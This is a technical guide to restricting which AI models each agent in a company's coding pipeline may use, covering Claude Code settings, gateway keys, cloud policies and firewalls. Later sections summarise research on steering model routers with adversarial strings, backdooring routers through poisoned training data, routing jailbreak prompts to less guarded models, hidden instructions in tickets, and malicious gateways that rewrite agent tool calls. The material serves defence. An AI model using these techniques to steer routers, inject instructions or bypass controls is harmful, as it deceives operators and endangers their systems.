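All three responses keep the unlisted model out. Substitution also lets the work continue, but the replacement may be unsuitable for the task. A hidden instruction in a ticket could get the orchestrator to request an unlisted model, and the worker would then start on whatever model the software substitutes. If the software doesn't report the substitution, the company sees that the worker performed badly but has no reason to suspect its model.

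The deployer should refuse to run on a substitute model. A release can usually wait for a person to correct the model's name, while a bad release can take the shop offline. The orchestrator should refuse too, because its plan determines what every other agent does. The coder can accept a substitute with a notice, since its tests and a developer's review check its work before it reaches customers. The reader can also accept one, but it often runs unattended, so its notice should go to a log that somebody checks. None of the four should run on a silent substitute. Silent substitution is tolerable only for chores such as writing session titles, and even there a log entry takes almost no effort.

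Users are likely to ask for exceptions when the allowlist blocks their requests, particularly if the only listed model is down. Vercel lets team owners create an API key that is exempt from the allowlist, and recommends giving it an expiry date. The key also bypasses the provider list and the data retention rules, so it removes more restrictions than most emergencies require. Adding one model to the list for a day is a smaller exception, and on Vercel the change takes effect within a couple of minutes.

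### The example company's finished list

The company allows three of the 40 models. It has tested Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and it is still testing Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

| Agent | Listed models | If a request names another model |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Opus 5 | Refuse |
| Reader | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5 | Use Haiku 5.5 and log it |
| Coder | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | Use Sonnet 5 and tell the developer |
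| Deployer | Opus 5 | Refuse |

All three models come from one supplier, so a single government decision could rule out the whole list for some kinds of work. The company has no defence contracts and accepts this risk. It still keeps test results for one model from another developer, and its lawyer reviews the risk before the company bids for public work.

In managed settings, the administrator lists the three full version names and turns on exact matching. Prefix matching would let in Opus 5.5 through the entry for Opus 5, and Sonnet 5.5 through the entry for Sonnet 5. The minimum version of Claude Code is 2.1.293, which Anthropic recommends for Haiku 5.5 and which supports exact matching. Opus 5 comes first on the list because, with `enforceAvailableModels` on, a developer who picks Default gets the first available entry. If that were Haiku 5.5, the orchestrator would run on a model that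 the company approved only for reading.

Claude Code's single list can't enforce the whole table. Four agents and three models make 12 pairs, and the company wants to permit only six, which excludes pairs such as the deployer on Haiku 5.5. The company also wants the deployer to be refused when its model isn't listed, but Claude Code substitutes another model. Enforcing both rules requires a check outside Claude Code that identifies which worker sent the request.

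## Choosing where to enforce the list

A company can check requests against its list in four places: the agent program on the developer's machine, the gateway, the cloud or model provider, and the network between them. Each check misses some requests, so most companies need more than one.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | Who can change the rule | What never reaches it | What happens if it fails |
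|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Model and worker type | Administrators, and users of unmanaged machines | Requests from other programs and many hosted sessions | Often lets requests through |
| Gateway | Key, model name and full text | Gateway administrators | Requests sent directly to a provider | Usually stops requests |
| Provider's policy | Account and model | Cloud or organisation administrators | Requests to other providers or with exempt credentials | Varies, and a missing policy often permits everything |
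| Network rule | Origin, destination and sometimes the account | Network administrators | Requests from other networks | Depends on the rule |

### The agent program

Claude Code checks the model before a request leaves the machine, so it can show developers a menu of approved models and explain a refusal immediately. This check is weaker if developers control the machine. An organisation can deliver managed settings from Anthropic's servers or store them on each device. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* calls server delivery "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On an unmanaged machine, a developer can avoid server-managed settings without administrator rights, for example by running an old or modified copy of Claude Code. A developer can also export a different `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which stops Claude Code from fetching the settings.

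Settings stored on a device are harder to bypass, because the operating system can prevent ordinary users from editing them. The example company needs this method anyway, because its sessions use the gateway's address instead of Anthropic's and so don't receive settings from Anthropic's servers.

Companies that use both methods can disable their own list by accident. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code by default takes nearly all its policy from the highest-ranked source that delivers any, and server settings rank above device settings. If a company keeps its model list in a file on every machine and an administrator then changes an unrelated setting in the web console, machines that receive the console's settings stop using the list in the file. Claude Code shows no warning when this happens, but the `/status` command shows which sources it used and skipped.

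Settings on a device also don't apply to sessions that run elsewhere. By default, Claude Code's cloud sessions run on Anthropic's virtual machines, which don't have the company's settings file. Settings from the web console do apply to most of these sessions, so a company with local and cloud sessions may need the list in both the file and the console.

Cowork, a tab for agent work in the Claude Desktop app, has the opposite gap. It never receives the console's settings, but it normally reads the settings file on the user's machine. If the company turns on an option that isolates Cowork in a full virtual machine, Cowork can't read that file either. In one guide, Anthropic lists local Claude Code sessions in the desktop app as covered by settings on the device, but in another it excludes them, so a company that uses these sessions should test whether the settings apply.

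OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of central settings for its coding agent, Codex: requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Requirements can restrict the sandbox, web search, the approval of actions and the external tool servers that Codex may use. OpenAI doesn't mention a model list among them, so a company using Codex should plan to enforce its list elsewhere.

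### The gateway

A gateway can check requests from any program that uses it. In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, an administrator can attach a list of allowed models to each key or team. In an example from LiteLLM's *Restrict Model Access*, a key's list contains two OpenAI models, so the gateway refuses a request for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the list is attached to the key, the result is the same whether the request comes from Claude Code or a short script.

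Separate keys also let the gateway tell workers apart and apply a different list to each. If every worker uses the same key, the gateway can't easily distinguish the reader's requests from the deployer's. The gateway treats any program that has the deployer's key as the deployer, so the company has to keep that key away from the other workers.

Gateways often let administrators give a model a custom name, and a check on that name alone could miss a change in the model behind it. Vercel avoids this by checking the underlying model. But it exempts private models (endpoints the team registered itself), so anyone reviewing the allowlist has to review those separately.

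The gateway cannot control requests that bypass it. A developer with a provider's API key can call that provider directly and use any model the account permits. The company should therefore store its provider keys only on the gateway. Even then, a developer can sign up for a personal account, which only a network rule can address. These measures work only if the gateway is trustworthy.

### The provider's policy

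The provider makes the last check before a model runs, and nobody can remove it by changing the developer's machine or the gateway.

Google Cloud's version is an organisation policy called `vertexai.allowedModels`. Each entry names a publisher, a model and an action, such as `publishers/google/models/gemini-3.5-flash:predict`, so it can let people run a model without letting them fine-tune it. According to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*, the policy applies to all principals, meaning every person or program with a Google Cloud identity, and can't vary by user. A company could still use different lists by giving each worker type its own project.

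Google's policy has several gaps. If nobody sets a policy, every model is allowed. A project's policy can override the policies above it, so the organisation has to control who may edit project policies. The policy covers only Model Garden, Google's model catalogue, not the separate registry where companies keep their own models.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models from many developers, used to require customers to enable each model before using it. *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* announced that serverless models are now available automatically and that the page for enabling them is gone. Models that a customer had blocked with a policy stayed blocked, but customers who had relied on leaving models switched off now have to write a policy to block them.

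AWS can enforce the list through an identity policy, which controls users and roles in one account, or a service control policy, which limits what every member account in an organisation can do. AWS recommends denying all models except those on the list. Its example for a single account denies the two main actions for running unlisted models, which also blocks those models in a newer interface that depends on the same actions. Batch jobs use a separate action, which the example omits, so a company that copies it should test whether batch jobs can still use unlisted models.

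Service control policies don't apply to the organisation's management account, users from outside the organisation, or the special roles that AWS services use to work with each other, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. The model list would therefore not restrict a gateway in the management account. Bedrock also has API keys that work outside the usual role-based sign-in, and AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a policy that blocks them.

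Microsoft checks the list of approved models when somebody deploys a model rather than on every request. According to Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy*, a router deployment fails if the developer includes an unapproved model among those the router may choose from. When an administrator removes a model from the list, Microsoft only flags existing deployments that use it, which can take up to 24 hours, and somebody has to change or delete them. Administrators can also set the policy to audit instead of deny, so that it reports violations without stopping them.

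Anthropic enforces model restrictions for Enterprise plans on its own servers, but they don't suit a gateway because they exempt the organisation's service keys, the natural choice for a gateway that serves many people. The Claude Console, where companies manage API access, has no control for restricting models. If a company's gateway calls Anthropic's API with a service key, Anthropic therefore doesn't limit which models the gateway can use. The Enterprise restrictions also don't yet cover Claude in Chrome or Claude Security.

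### Network rules

A network rule can control which services a machine may reach and, in some cases, which account it may use. It usually can't check which model a request names, because the request is encrypted. For a company with a gateway, the most useful rule is a firewall rule that blocks every machine except the gateway from reaching the model providers' addresses, so a developer's personal API key doesn't work from the office.

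Some companies can't block Anthropic's address because their staff use Claude directly. They can instead restrict which accounts staff use, as Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes. The company's proxy decrypts each request to Anthropic and adds a header that lists the permitted organisations. Anthropic then refuses requests from any other organisation, including those made through a developer's personal account.

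Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* covers the reverse problem, in which somebody uses the company's account from elsewhere. Anthropic checks the source address of every authenticated request against the company's list of approved addresses, so a stolen login doesn't work from an unapproved network.

Neither rule selects models. Anthropic notes that a similar header for its government customers applies only to traffic that passes through the proxy, so the rule might not cover a laptop on a home connection unless the company routes the laptop's traffic through the office.

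### Hiding a model or blocking it

Taking a model off a menu doesn't necessarily stop anyone from using it. In LiteLLM, a key's model list both hides and blocks the models it leaves out. LiteLLM's *Model Discovery* describes another setting, `discoverable: false`, which removes a model from listings, though requests that name it still work. This setting is meant for models that only the company's own services call and that would clutter a chat menu.

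| Control | In the menu | Request that names the model |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, `discoverable: false` | Hidden | Works |
| LiteLLM, model list on a key | Hidden | Refused |
| Microsoft, policy on a router | Visible, but can't be selected | Deployment refused |
| Anthropic, Enterprise restriction in old versions of Claude Code | Visible | Refused |

Anthropic also warns that the model menus on its website and in its desktop app are a convenience for users and don't enforce the allowlist. Microsoft leaves blocked models visible so that developers can see what exists and ask for approval. Showing them is probably the better design for people, who might otherwise look for a missing model through a personal account.

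Hiding a model from the menu doesn't stop an agent from writing the model's name directly into an argument or a command. The agent may have got the name from its training data, an old configuration file or a ticket written by a stranger. The Cursor user who switched off Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only hidden it, and a worker still ran on it. An administrator can test whether a product blocks unlisted models or only hides them by requesting one with the worker's own key.

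### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if it lets requests through when it breaks, and fails closed if it blocks them. Claude Code can do either, depending on its settings. If a company lists only Sonnet 4.5, turns on `enforceAvailableModels` and later loses access to that model, Claude Code skips the enforcement, and the Default option selects Opus 5.5 on most accounts. Since the only warning appears in debug mode, the company could use an unapproved model for months without noticing.

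If `deniedModels` leaves no model for Default to use, the session doesn't start, and the error message shows which setting to fix. Developers lose a few hours of work, but someone finds the mistake the same day.

If Claude Code or Codex can't fetch its central settings and has no usable saved copy, it starts without them. A developer can therefore get around the policy by deleting the saved copy and interfering with the download. Administrators can make Claude Code exit instead by turning on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, but then nobody who depends on those settings can start it while Anthropic's server is unreachable. The sign-in command still works, because an expired login may have caused the failure.

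Controls that fail closed can also block legitimate work, as LiteLLM's users found on 23 February 2026. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how the gateway refused Claude Sonnet 4.6, then a new model, to keys that permitted every Anthropic model. An administrator had reloaded LiteLLM's price list, which included the new model, but the reload didn't update a second list, held in memory, that LiteLLM used to look up which company made each model. LiteLLM couldn't identify Sonnet 4.6 as an Anthropic model, so it rejected every request for the model until developers deployed a fix about three hours later.

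Older models kept working, and the bug didn't let anyone use a forbidden model. For a deployer, three hours without releases is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping forbidden models blocked. A company whose agents answer customers might want a tested second model on the list, so that failing closed doesn't leave customers without answers.

### The example company's three layers

The example company uses a provider's policy as the outer limit, gateway keys to separate the workers, and Claude Code's settings for convenience. It can't get the outer limit from Anthropic's API, so it buys its Claude models through Bedrock, after checking that Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are available there. The gateway runs in a member account under a service control policy that denies every other model. The company tests other models in a separate account. It also deletes the gateway's credentials for all other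 providers and uses a firewall that lets only the gateway reach Bedrock.

The gateway has four keys, one for each kind of agent, and each key permits only the models that the company's finished list allows for that kind of agent. Workers inside one Claude Code session share that session's key, so the company runs each worker as a separate session, which a small launcher program starts with the right key. The orchestrator can request a deployer from the launcher and suggest a model, but it can't read the keys.

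Now suppose a hidden instruction in a ticket causes the orchestrator to request a deployer on Haiku 4.5, an older model. The launcher passes the model name to Claude Code. Haiku 4.5 isn't on the company's managed list, so Claude Code shows a warning. It then starts the session on Opus 5, the first available model on the list, and no request for Haiku 4.5 leaves the machine.

If somebody forgot to install the managed settings on that machine, Claude Code sends the request to the gateway. The deployer's key permits only Opus 5, so LiteLLM returns an error that names the permitted model and the one requested. If an administrator has also attached the wrong list to the key, the request reaches Bedrock, where the service control policy blocks it. The gateway then receives an "AccessDeniedException", which AWS discusses in *How do I resolve the "AccessDeniedException" error*.

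Only the gateway can stop the same request if it names Haiku 5.5 instead:

| Layer | Deployer on Haiku 4.5 | Deployer on Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Replaces it with Opus 5 | Allows it |
| Gateway | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Bedrock | Refuses it | Allows it |

Claude Code and Bedrock both have to permit Haiku 5.5 because the reader uses it. The company has three checks on which models it uses, but only the gateway's four lists restrict which worker uses which model, so those lists are the most important to review. The company could add a second check by giving each worker type its own AWS role, with a policy that permits only that worker's models, and having the gateway use the matching role for each request. This would be worth the trouble for the deployer.

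The layers can also interfere with each other. If the orchestrator requests a reader on an unlisted model, Claude Code substitutes Opus 5, and the gateway refuses the request because the reader's key doesn't permit Opus 5. The company wanted the reader to continue on Haiku 5.5 and log the change, so the launcher has to substitute Haiku 5.5 before it starts Claude Code.

When the company approves another model, it should update Bedrock first, then the gateway, and Claude Code last, so that developers never see a model in the menu that a later check rejects. To withdraw a model from every worker quickly, it should also start with Bedrock, because one change there covers every request the gateway sends.

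## Using an automatic router safely

The provider's policy and the firewall limit the example company's gateway to three models, but its router could still choose the wrong one for a particular worker. The choice depends on the text of the request, and strangers write some of that text.

### How a trained router decides

Most research on trained routers covers a choice between a "strong" model that costs more and a "weak" one that costs less. The router scores how much each request needs the strong model and applies a threshold:

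**model(x) = strong if S(x) ≥ τ, and weak if S(x) < τ**

Here x is the request, S is the scoring function and τ is the threshold. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The router scores the strong model at 0.36 and the weak model at 0.64, so the weak model answers. An attacker then adds a short string that makes the question no harder, but the strong model's score rises to 0.56 and the strong model answers instead.

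The scoring function learns from comparisons of different models' answers to the same questions. Most of the experiments on steering routers use RouteLLM, an open-source collection of routers with four scoring methods:

- The similarity router finds earlier questions that resemble the new one and estimates from them which model will do better.
- The factorisation router represents each model and each question as a list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict how well the model will answer.
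- The BERT router is a small text classifier that predicts which model's answer people would prefer.
- The Llama router is a language model with 8 billion parameters that rates how hard the question is.

The operator sets the threshold by scoring a sample of ordinary requests. If 20% of requests should go to the strong model, the threshold is the score that 80% of the sample falls below. This works only while real traffic resembles the sample. Shafran and colleagues found that a threshold based on chat questions sent about 98% of school maths and multiple-choice questions to the strong model. A company could cause a similar jump by adding a worker that handles a new kind of task.

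Routers can also make systematic errors on ordinary requests. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three routers trained on preference data and two commercial ones, and found that they often chose a model based on the request's category. A BERT-based router sent every coding and maths question to the most powerful model, even when a simpler one would have been enough. A company whose agents mostly write code would save almost nothing with such a router.

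### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow the term *control plane* from computer networking and use it for software that decides which models handle a request. A control plane has *integrity* if nobody can subvert its decisions through the wording of a request. Testing for this requires a policy that defines acceptable decisions. Their example allows at most a fraction ε of requests to reach the strong model:

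**(requests sent to the strong model) ÷ (all requests) ≤ ε**

If ε is 0.2, a router that handles a million requests may send up to 200,000 of them to the strong model. An attack succeeds if it pushes the number above that.

An attacker might do this to increase the company's bill, or to get the strong model's answers from a service that charges a low flat price. Either way, the answers look normal or better, so reading them won't reveal the attack. The attacker needs to control only part of the prompt, and anyone who files a ticket with the example company can do that.

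The policy limits the strong model's share of requests, regardless of which requests it receives. If an attacker pushes a harmful request down to the weak model, that share falls and the policy still holds. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of attack. *Cost escalation* sends easy requests to the strong model. *Quality hijacking* sends hard requests to the weak model to make the answers worse. *Safety bypass* sends harmful requests to a model that is less likely to refuse them.

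### Attacks that raise the bill

Shafran and colleagues looked for ten-token strings that would raise a router's score when placed before any question. They set the four RouteLLM routers to send about half of questions to the strong model, and tested the strings on 272 questions from three benchmarks. When they had access to the router's scores, the strings moved between 73% and 100% of the weak model's questions to the strong model, depending on the router and the benchmark, and moved none the other way. On school maths, where the strong model was much better, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

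Strings developed against one router also worked on others, although less reliably. They moved about 70% of the weak model's questions on average, and only 16% in one combination of routers on multiple-choice questions. Shafran and colleagues then tried the same 40 strings on commercial routers whose workings they couldn't see:

| Router | Questions sent to the strong model before the attack | Effect of the strings | Cost of 72 questions |
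|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79–91% of the rest to the strong model | Rose from $0.13 to $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15–21% of the rest | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of the 40 strings moved every question, the others none | Rose from $0.03 to $0.25 with those 9 |

Tang and colleagues developed a more effective attack on routers of this kind. The attacker only needs to see which model answered, which several commercial routers disclose so that customers can check their bills. The attacker sends the router 120 questions, which cost $0.98 on OpenRouter, and uses the results to build an imitation router to practise on. On OpenRouter, the attack raised the average share of questions that reached a strong model from 27% to 74%. The cost per token rose 2.7 times on one benchmark and 2.9 times on another.

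The results varied a lot by type of question and by router. On OpenRouter, the share of multiple-choice questions sent to the strong models rose from 12% to 89%, but the share for a set of difficult user queries rose only from 57% to 61%. Among the seven open-source routers that Tang and colleagues attacked, the average share sent to the strong models rose by 53 percentage points on the similarity router but by only 7 on P2L.

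They also tried GPT-5's automatic mode on the web, which doesn't show which model answered. They added a string developed against OpenRouter to 50 questions and looked for indirect signs that the model had changed. A judge model preferred the answers to the altered questions 64% of the time. A classifier trained to recognise the style of GPT-5's slower "Thinking" mode scored those answers 0.69 on average, compared with 0.41 for the originals. Both results suggest that the string worked, but the sample was small (64% of 50 is 32 against 18), and a string could change the style of an answer without changing the model. Ticket authors at the example company would be in the same position, because they never see which model read their ticket.

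Attackers can also interfere with a router's training. Some routers learn from public websites where anyone can rate models' answers. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, added a trigger phrase to a tenth of the simple questions in a training set and labelled those questions as needing the strong model. The Llama router then sent 97.93% of test questions containing the phrase to the strong model, and the factorisation router sent 85.91%. The factorisation router's accuracy on questions without the phrase fell by only 0.2%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor. The researchers changed the dataset themselves, but altering a tenth of the simple questions on a busy public site would be much harder.

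The backdoor barely affected the similarity router, which has no trained parameters, and never moved more than 1.31% of questions. Lin and colleagues also found this router the hardest to steer once it was running. An attacker who didn't know how the routers worked succeeded on 30.21% of simple questions with the similarity router and 68.75% with the Llama router. An attacker who knew the Llama router's internals succeeded on 76.50%. (The paper's introduction gives 72.77% for neural-network routers, which matches neither figure in its results table.)

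The similarity router's advantage is against poisoned training data, so resistance to steering isn't a good reason for a company to choose it. When Shafran and colleagues could see its scores, they rerouted at least 90% of the questions it would have sent to the weak model. It was also slow in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, taking 8 seconds to route a request, compared with 0.04 seconds for the BERT router.

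Retraining a router on a company's own traffic creates a similar vulnerability. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that an attacker who keeps submitting requests and can see where they are routed may be able to bias later versions of the router. The example company could reduce this risk by leaving tickets out of the training data.

These four teams attacked routers with benchmark questions, which averaged under 500 characters in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An agent's prompt also contains long instructions and the task history, which might dilute the effect of a short string. Until somebody tests this, a company should assume that such strings work on agents too.

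### What the attack costs

Suppose a company's router handles a million requests. The strong model costs $0.05 per request, the weak model costs $0.005, and 20% of requests go to the strong model:

**200,000 × $0.05 + 800,000 × $0.005 = $14,000**

An attacker who controls a random tenth of the requests now sends all of them to the strong model. Of these 100,000 requests, 20,000 would have gone there anyway. The other 80,000 each cost $0.045 more than before:

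**$14,000 + 80,000 × $0.045 = $17,600**

The strong model's share rises to 28%, which breaks a policy of ε = 0.2, and the bill rises by 26%. In general, if s is the normal share, a is the attacker's part of the traffic and u is the fraction of the weak model's requests that the attack can move, then:

**new share = s + a × u × (1 − s)**

Shafran and colleagues measured an average of 70% for strings developed on a different router. At that rate, the strong model's share of requests would be 25.6% and the bill $16,520. No attack could raise this company's bill above $50,000, the price of sending every request to the strong model. If the router could also choose a model that costs $0.50 per request, the attacker's tenth of the requests could cost $50,000 alone.

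The operator could raise the threshold until the strong model's share is back to 20%. The policy then holds again, and the bill returns to $14,000. But if the attacker's requests still score above the new threshold, they make up 100,000 of the 200,000 requests the strong model handles. Only 100,000 of everyone else's requests reach the strong model, compared with 180,000 before the attack. The other 80,000, which the router would normally have sent there, now get weaker answers.

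Separate budgets prevent some of this damage. Shafran and colleagues suggest a threshold for each user, adjusted to keep that user's share of strong-model requests steady. They point out that some users have harder questions and an attacker could open a new account for every request. A budget for each worker type avoids the second problem because strangers can't create worker types. If somebody floods the example company with manipulated tickets, the reader may run out of strong-model requests, but the coder won't.

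### Attacks that reach a less guarded model

An attack that pushes requests to the weak model lowers the bill, so spending alerts won't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues tested routing with 250 harmful prompts. They asked each of 50 questions directly and in four jailbreak versions, worded to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral 8x7B, the weak one, to 76%. The routers sent about half the prompts to each model.

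| Router | Harmful answers without an attack on the router | Harmful answers under the most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama | 40.4% | 50.8% |

Most of the harm on three of these routers came from having Mixtral in the pool. The rate would have been 10.4% with GPT-4o alone, but routing some prompts to Mixtral raised it above 40% before anyone attacked the router. The BERT-based router that Kassem and colleagues tested started out worse, sending jailbreak attempts to weaker models without any manipulation.

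For agents, the greater concern is usually whether the model will follow a hidden instruction, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure. A stranger's ticket could contain both a string that steers the router to a weaker model and an instruction for that model to follow. *False Floors* (2026) treats these as different threats, because an injected instruction often arrives in a tool's output after the router has chosen a model. A defence that works against one may fail against the other. But in an agent's loop, the tool's output becomes part of the next prompt, so if the router chooses again on every turn, text in that output can affect its next choice.

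Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, claims in *PROMISQROUTE* (2025) that attackers can steer GPT-5's router with ordinary English. It reports that short phrases asking for a quick reply made ChatGPT switch to a less guarded model, which then complied with a jailbreak that the default model had refused. Its evidence is a series of screenshots without success rates. The company inferred the switch from fast replies and from differences in what ChatGPT refused, and it concedes that it could not be sure which model answered. A request for speed could also make a model less careful without any switch.

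Shafran and colleagues had tried the opposite, using four plain instructions that told the router to treat a question as complex. They concluded that this worked poorly in most cases, but the instructions did move many questions, often to the weak model instead of the strong one. With the factorisation router, no wording moved any question up to the strong model, and every wording moved down all the school maths questions that had previously gone to the strong model. With the BERT router, one wording moved nearly all of the weak model's maths questions up, while another moved 95% of the strong model's maths questions down.

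Zhang and colleagues had more success with readable text designed to steer requests to a weaker model. On the factorisation router, this text raised the rate of harmful answers from 42.8% to 63.7%. The result makes Adversa AI's explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened inside ChatGPT.

### Filtering out steering attempts

One way to protect a router is to detect manipulated requests before it scores them. Shafran and colleagues' first strings looked like gibberish, so they tried measuring *perplexity*, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. For the similarity router, filtering by perplexity caught 97% of manipulated maths questions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. They then developed strings that read more like ordinary text, and the filter caught none of them in the same test.

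Zhang and colleagues' filter, RerouteGuard, compares each new request with four normal ones. A small model judges whether the two requests in each pair are of the same kind, and the filter blocks the new request if at least three of the four comparisons suggest an attack. The check takes 0.009 seconds. In their tests it detected over 99% of attacks, including readable ones that a perplexity filter missed completely. They also had four routers vote on each request, but this hardly helped because strings that fool one router tend to fool the others.

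Half of the requests in those tests were attacks, while in real use attacks are probably rare. The paper puts the average false-positive rate below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. Taking these as the actual rates, and assuming that the filter catches 99% of attacks, a million requests would produce these results:

| Attacks per million requests | Attacks caught | False alarms at 2.5% | Alarms that are real attacks, at 2.5% | Alarms that are real attacks, at 4% |
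|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 12,500 | 98% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 22,500 | 81% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 24,975 | 4% | 2% |

If one request in a thousand is an attack, about 25 of every 26 blocked requests are legitimate. A million requests would include a thousand attacks, which would add only $36 to the bill at the prices in the earlier example. It makes no sense to block nearly 25,000 legitimate requests to save that much.

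The filter is more useful if a flagged request goes to a fixed model instead of being blocked. Shafran and colleagues mention sending it to the weak model, which would prevent the extra cost, but an attacker who wants the weak model could then trigger the filter on purpose. Where a model's resistance to manipulation matters more than its price, flagged requests should go to the better-guarded model. With 2.5% false alarms spread evenly over the traffic, that would cost about $900 per million requests.

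Some attacks will still get through. When Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of both the filter and a router, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded, depending on the target router. They built the filter mainly to stop cost escalation and trained it on simple questions, so it may be less effective against attempts to reach a weaker model, which are more dangerous for an agent with powerful tools.

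### Routing within an approved pool

Since neither the router nor the filter is reliable against a determined attacker, a router should choose only among models that the company has already approved for the worker making the request. The router's choice must come from that worker's effective set:

**model(x) ∈ effective set for the worker that sent x**

Unlike the limit on ε, this rule applies to every request. Software can check it without reading the request's text, so no wording can change the result. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* similarly warns against giving untrusted text to a router that is allowed to relax its own rules.

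Replit, a platform where people build software with an AI agent, turns on automatic routing by default for its Enterprise customers. The router chooses a model for each task, but only from the models that the customer's account and Workspace policies authorise, so it can't select a model or provider that an administrator has disabled. Open-source models are off until an administrator enables them.

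Replit's lists are less precise than the example company needs. A policy covers a whole Workspace, so two groups of users in the same Workspace can't have different lists. A separate switch controls faster model variants for all Workspaces at once, and the provider policies don't affect it. Customers must also keep at least one model enabled from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a company that isn't allowed to use one of those suppliers can't exclude it through these settings.

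A company should also check that a router uses only the models on the company's list. Shafran and colleagues planned to test a fourth commercial router, Martian, which was supposed to let customers specify the permitted models. In November 2024 it returned identical responses whatever list they supplied, so they concluded that it was probably ignoring the list and left it out of their experiments. A gateway that compares the router's choice with the list would detect this problem if the service accurately reports which model it used.

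The gateway has to make that check after the router chooses a model, because a request for "auto" doesn't name one to compare with the worker's list. The example company's gateway identifies the worker by its key, gives the router that worker's list, and checks the router's choice before sending the request to Bedrock. This resolves the router's part of the last row in the company's inventory, but switches triggered by a safety filter after this point need their own check.

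| Agent | Models the router may choose | What an attacker can gain by steering it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | No router, always Opus 5 | Nothing |
| Reader | Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5 | A higher bill, or summaries by Haiku 5.5 |
| Coder | Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 | A higher bill, or code by Sonnet 5 |
| Deployer | No router, always Opus 5 | Nothing |

The company also has the router choose a model once, when a worker starts, and keeps that model until the worker finishes. A ticket that the reader opens later can't affect the choice, but the orchestrator's description of the task still can, because it may repeat a stranger's words. However, a worker can't switch to a better model if its task turns out to be harder than it looked.

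An attacker who can steer the router can still choose the worst model on a worker's list. The company therefore has to test Haiku 5.5 as if it handled every ticket, including the most hostile ones, and remove it from the reader's list if it fails. Restricting the list also doesn't guarantee that a difficult ticket goes to the better of the two models. An attacker or a badly set threshold may send a long, confusing ticket to Haiku 5.5, and the orchestrator will then base its plan on a poor summary.

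## Vetting gateways and upstream providers

The example company's gateway checks each model choice before sending the request to Bedrock. The check gives no protection if an attacker controls the gateway, or if the upstream provider runs a different model under the approved name. The company therefore has to decide which gateways and providers to trust, and how to detect that it has trusted the wrong one.

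### What an intermediary can read and change

Agents connect to model providers over TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic. TLS secures a connection between two machines, so when a company uses a gateway, the agent's secure connection ends at the gateway. The gateway decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second secure connection, and the answer returns the same way. Nobody else on the network can read the traffic, but the gateway can read all of it in plain text and change it without the agent or the provider noticing. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested an ordinary gateway by placing different markers in the prompt, the answer and the provider's key, and the gateway exposed all three.

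Gateways can also form chains. A developer might buy access from a reseller, which gets it from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the company running the model. The developer configures only the connection to the reseller and may not know the others exist, yet each of them can read and alter the traffic.

Altered answers are more dangerous for agents than for people who use a chatbot. A person can doubt a false answer before acting on it, but an agent's program often carries out tool calls without asking anyone. Suppose the model tells the example company's deployer to release build 214, and a malicious gateway changes the number to 209, an old build with a known security hole. The deployer receives a valid call to a tool that it may use, and releases the old build. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not prevent this, because the gateway changes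 the call after the model has answered.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) tested 400 malicious changes on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Some replaced the model's answer or added a tool call to it. Others also rewrote the explanation around the call to give a developer reading along a plausible reason for it. Without extra protection, none of the four agents stopped any kind of change. A list of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed each answer both helped, but neither stopped every attack.

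### A study of 428 services

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for tampering in services that people already use. They bought access to 28 paid services on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They call these services routers, although many just forward requests without choosing a model.

Crosley (2026) explains the method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers opened an account with each service and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no damage. They executed every tool call the service returned and watched for network connections, file changes and unusual processes. They counted a service as malicious only if it had changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also planted passwords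 and keys in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them.

| Behaviour | Paid services (28) | Free services (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

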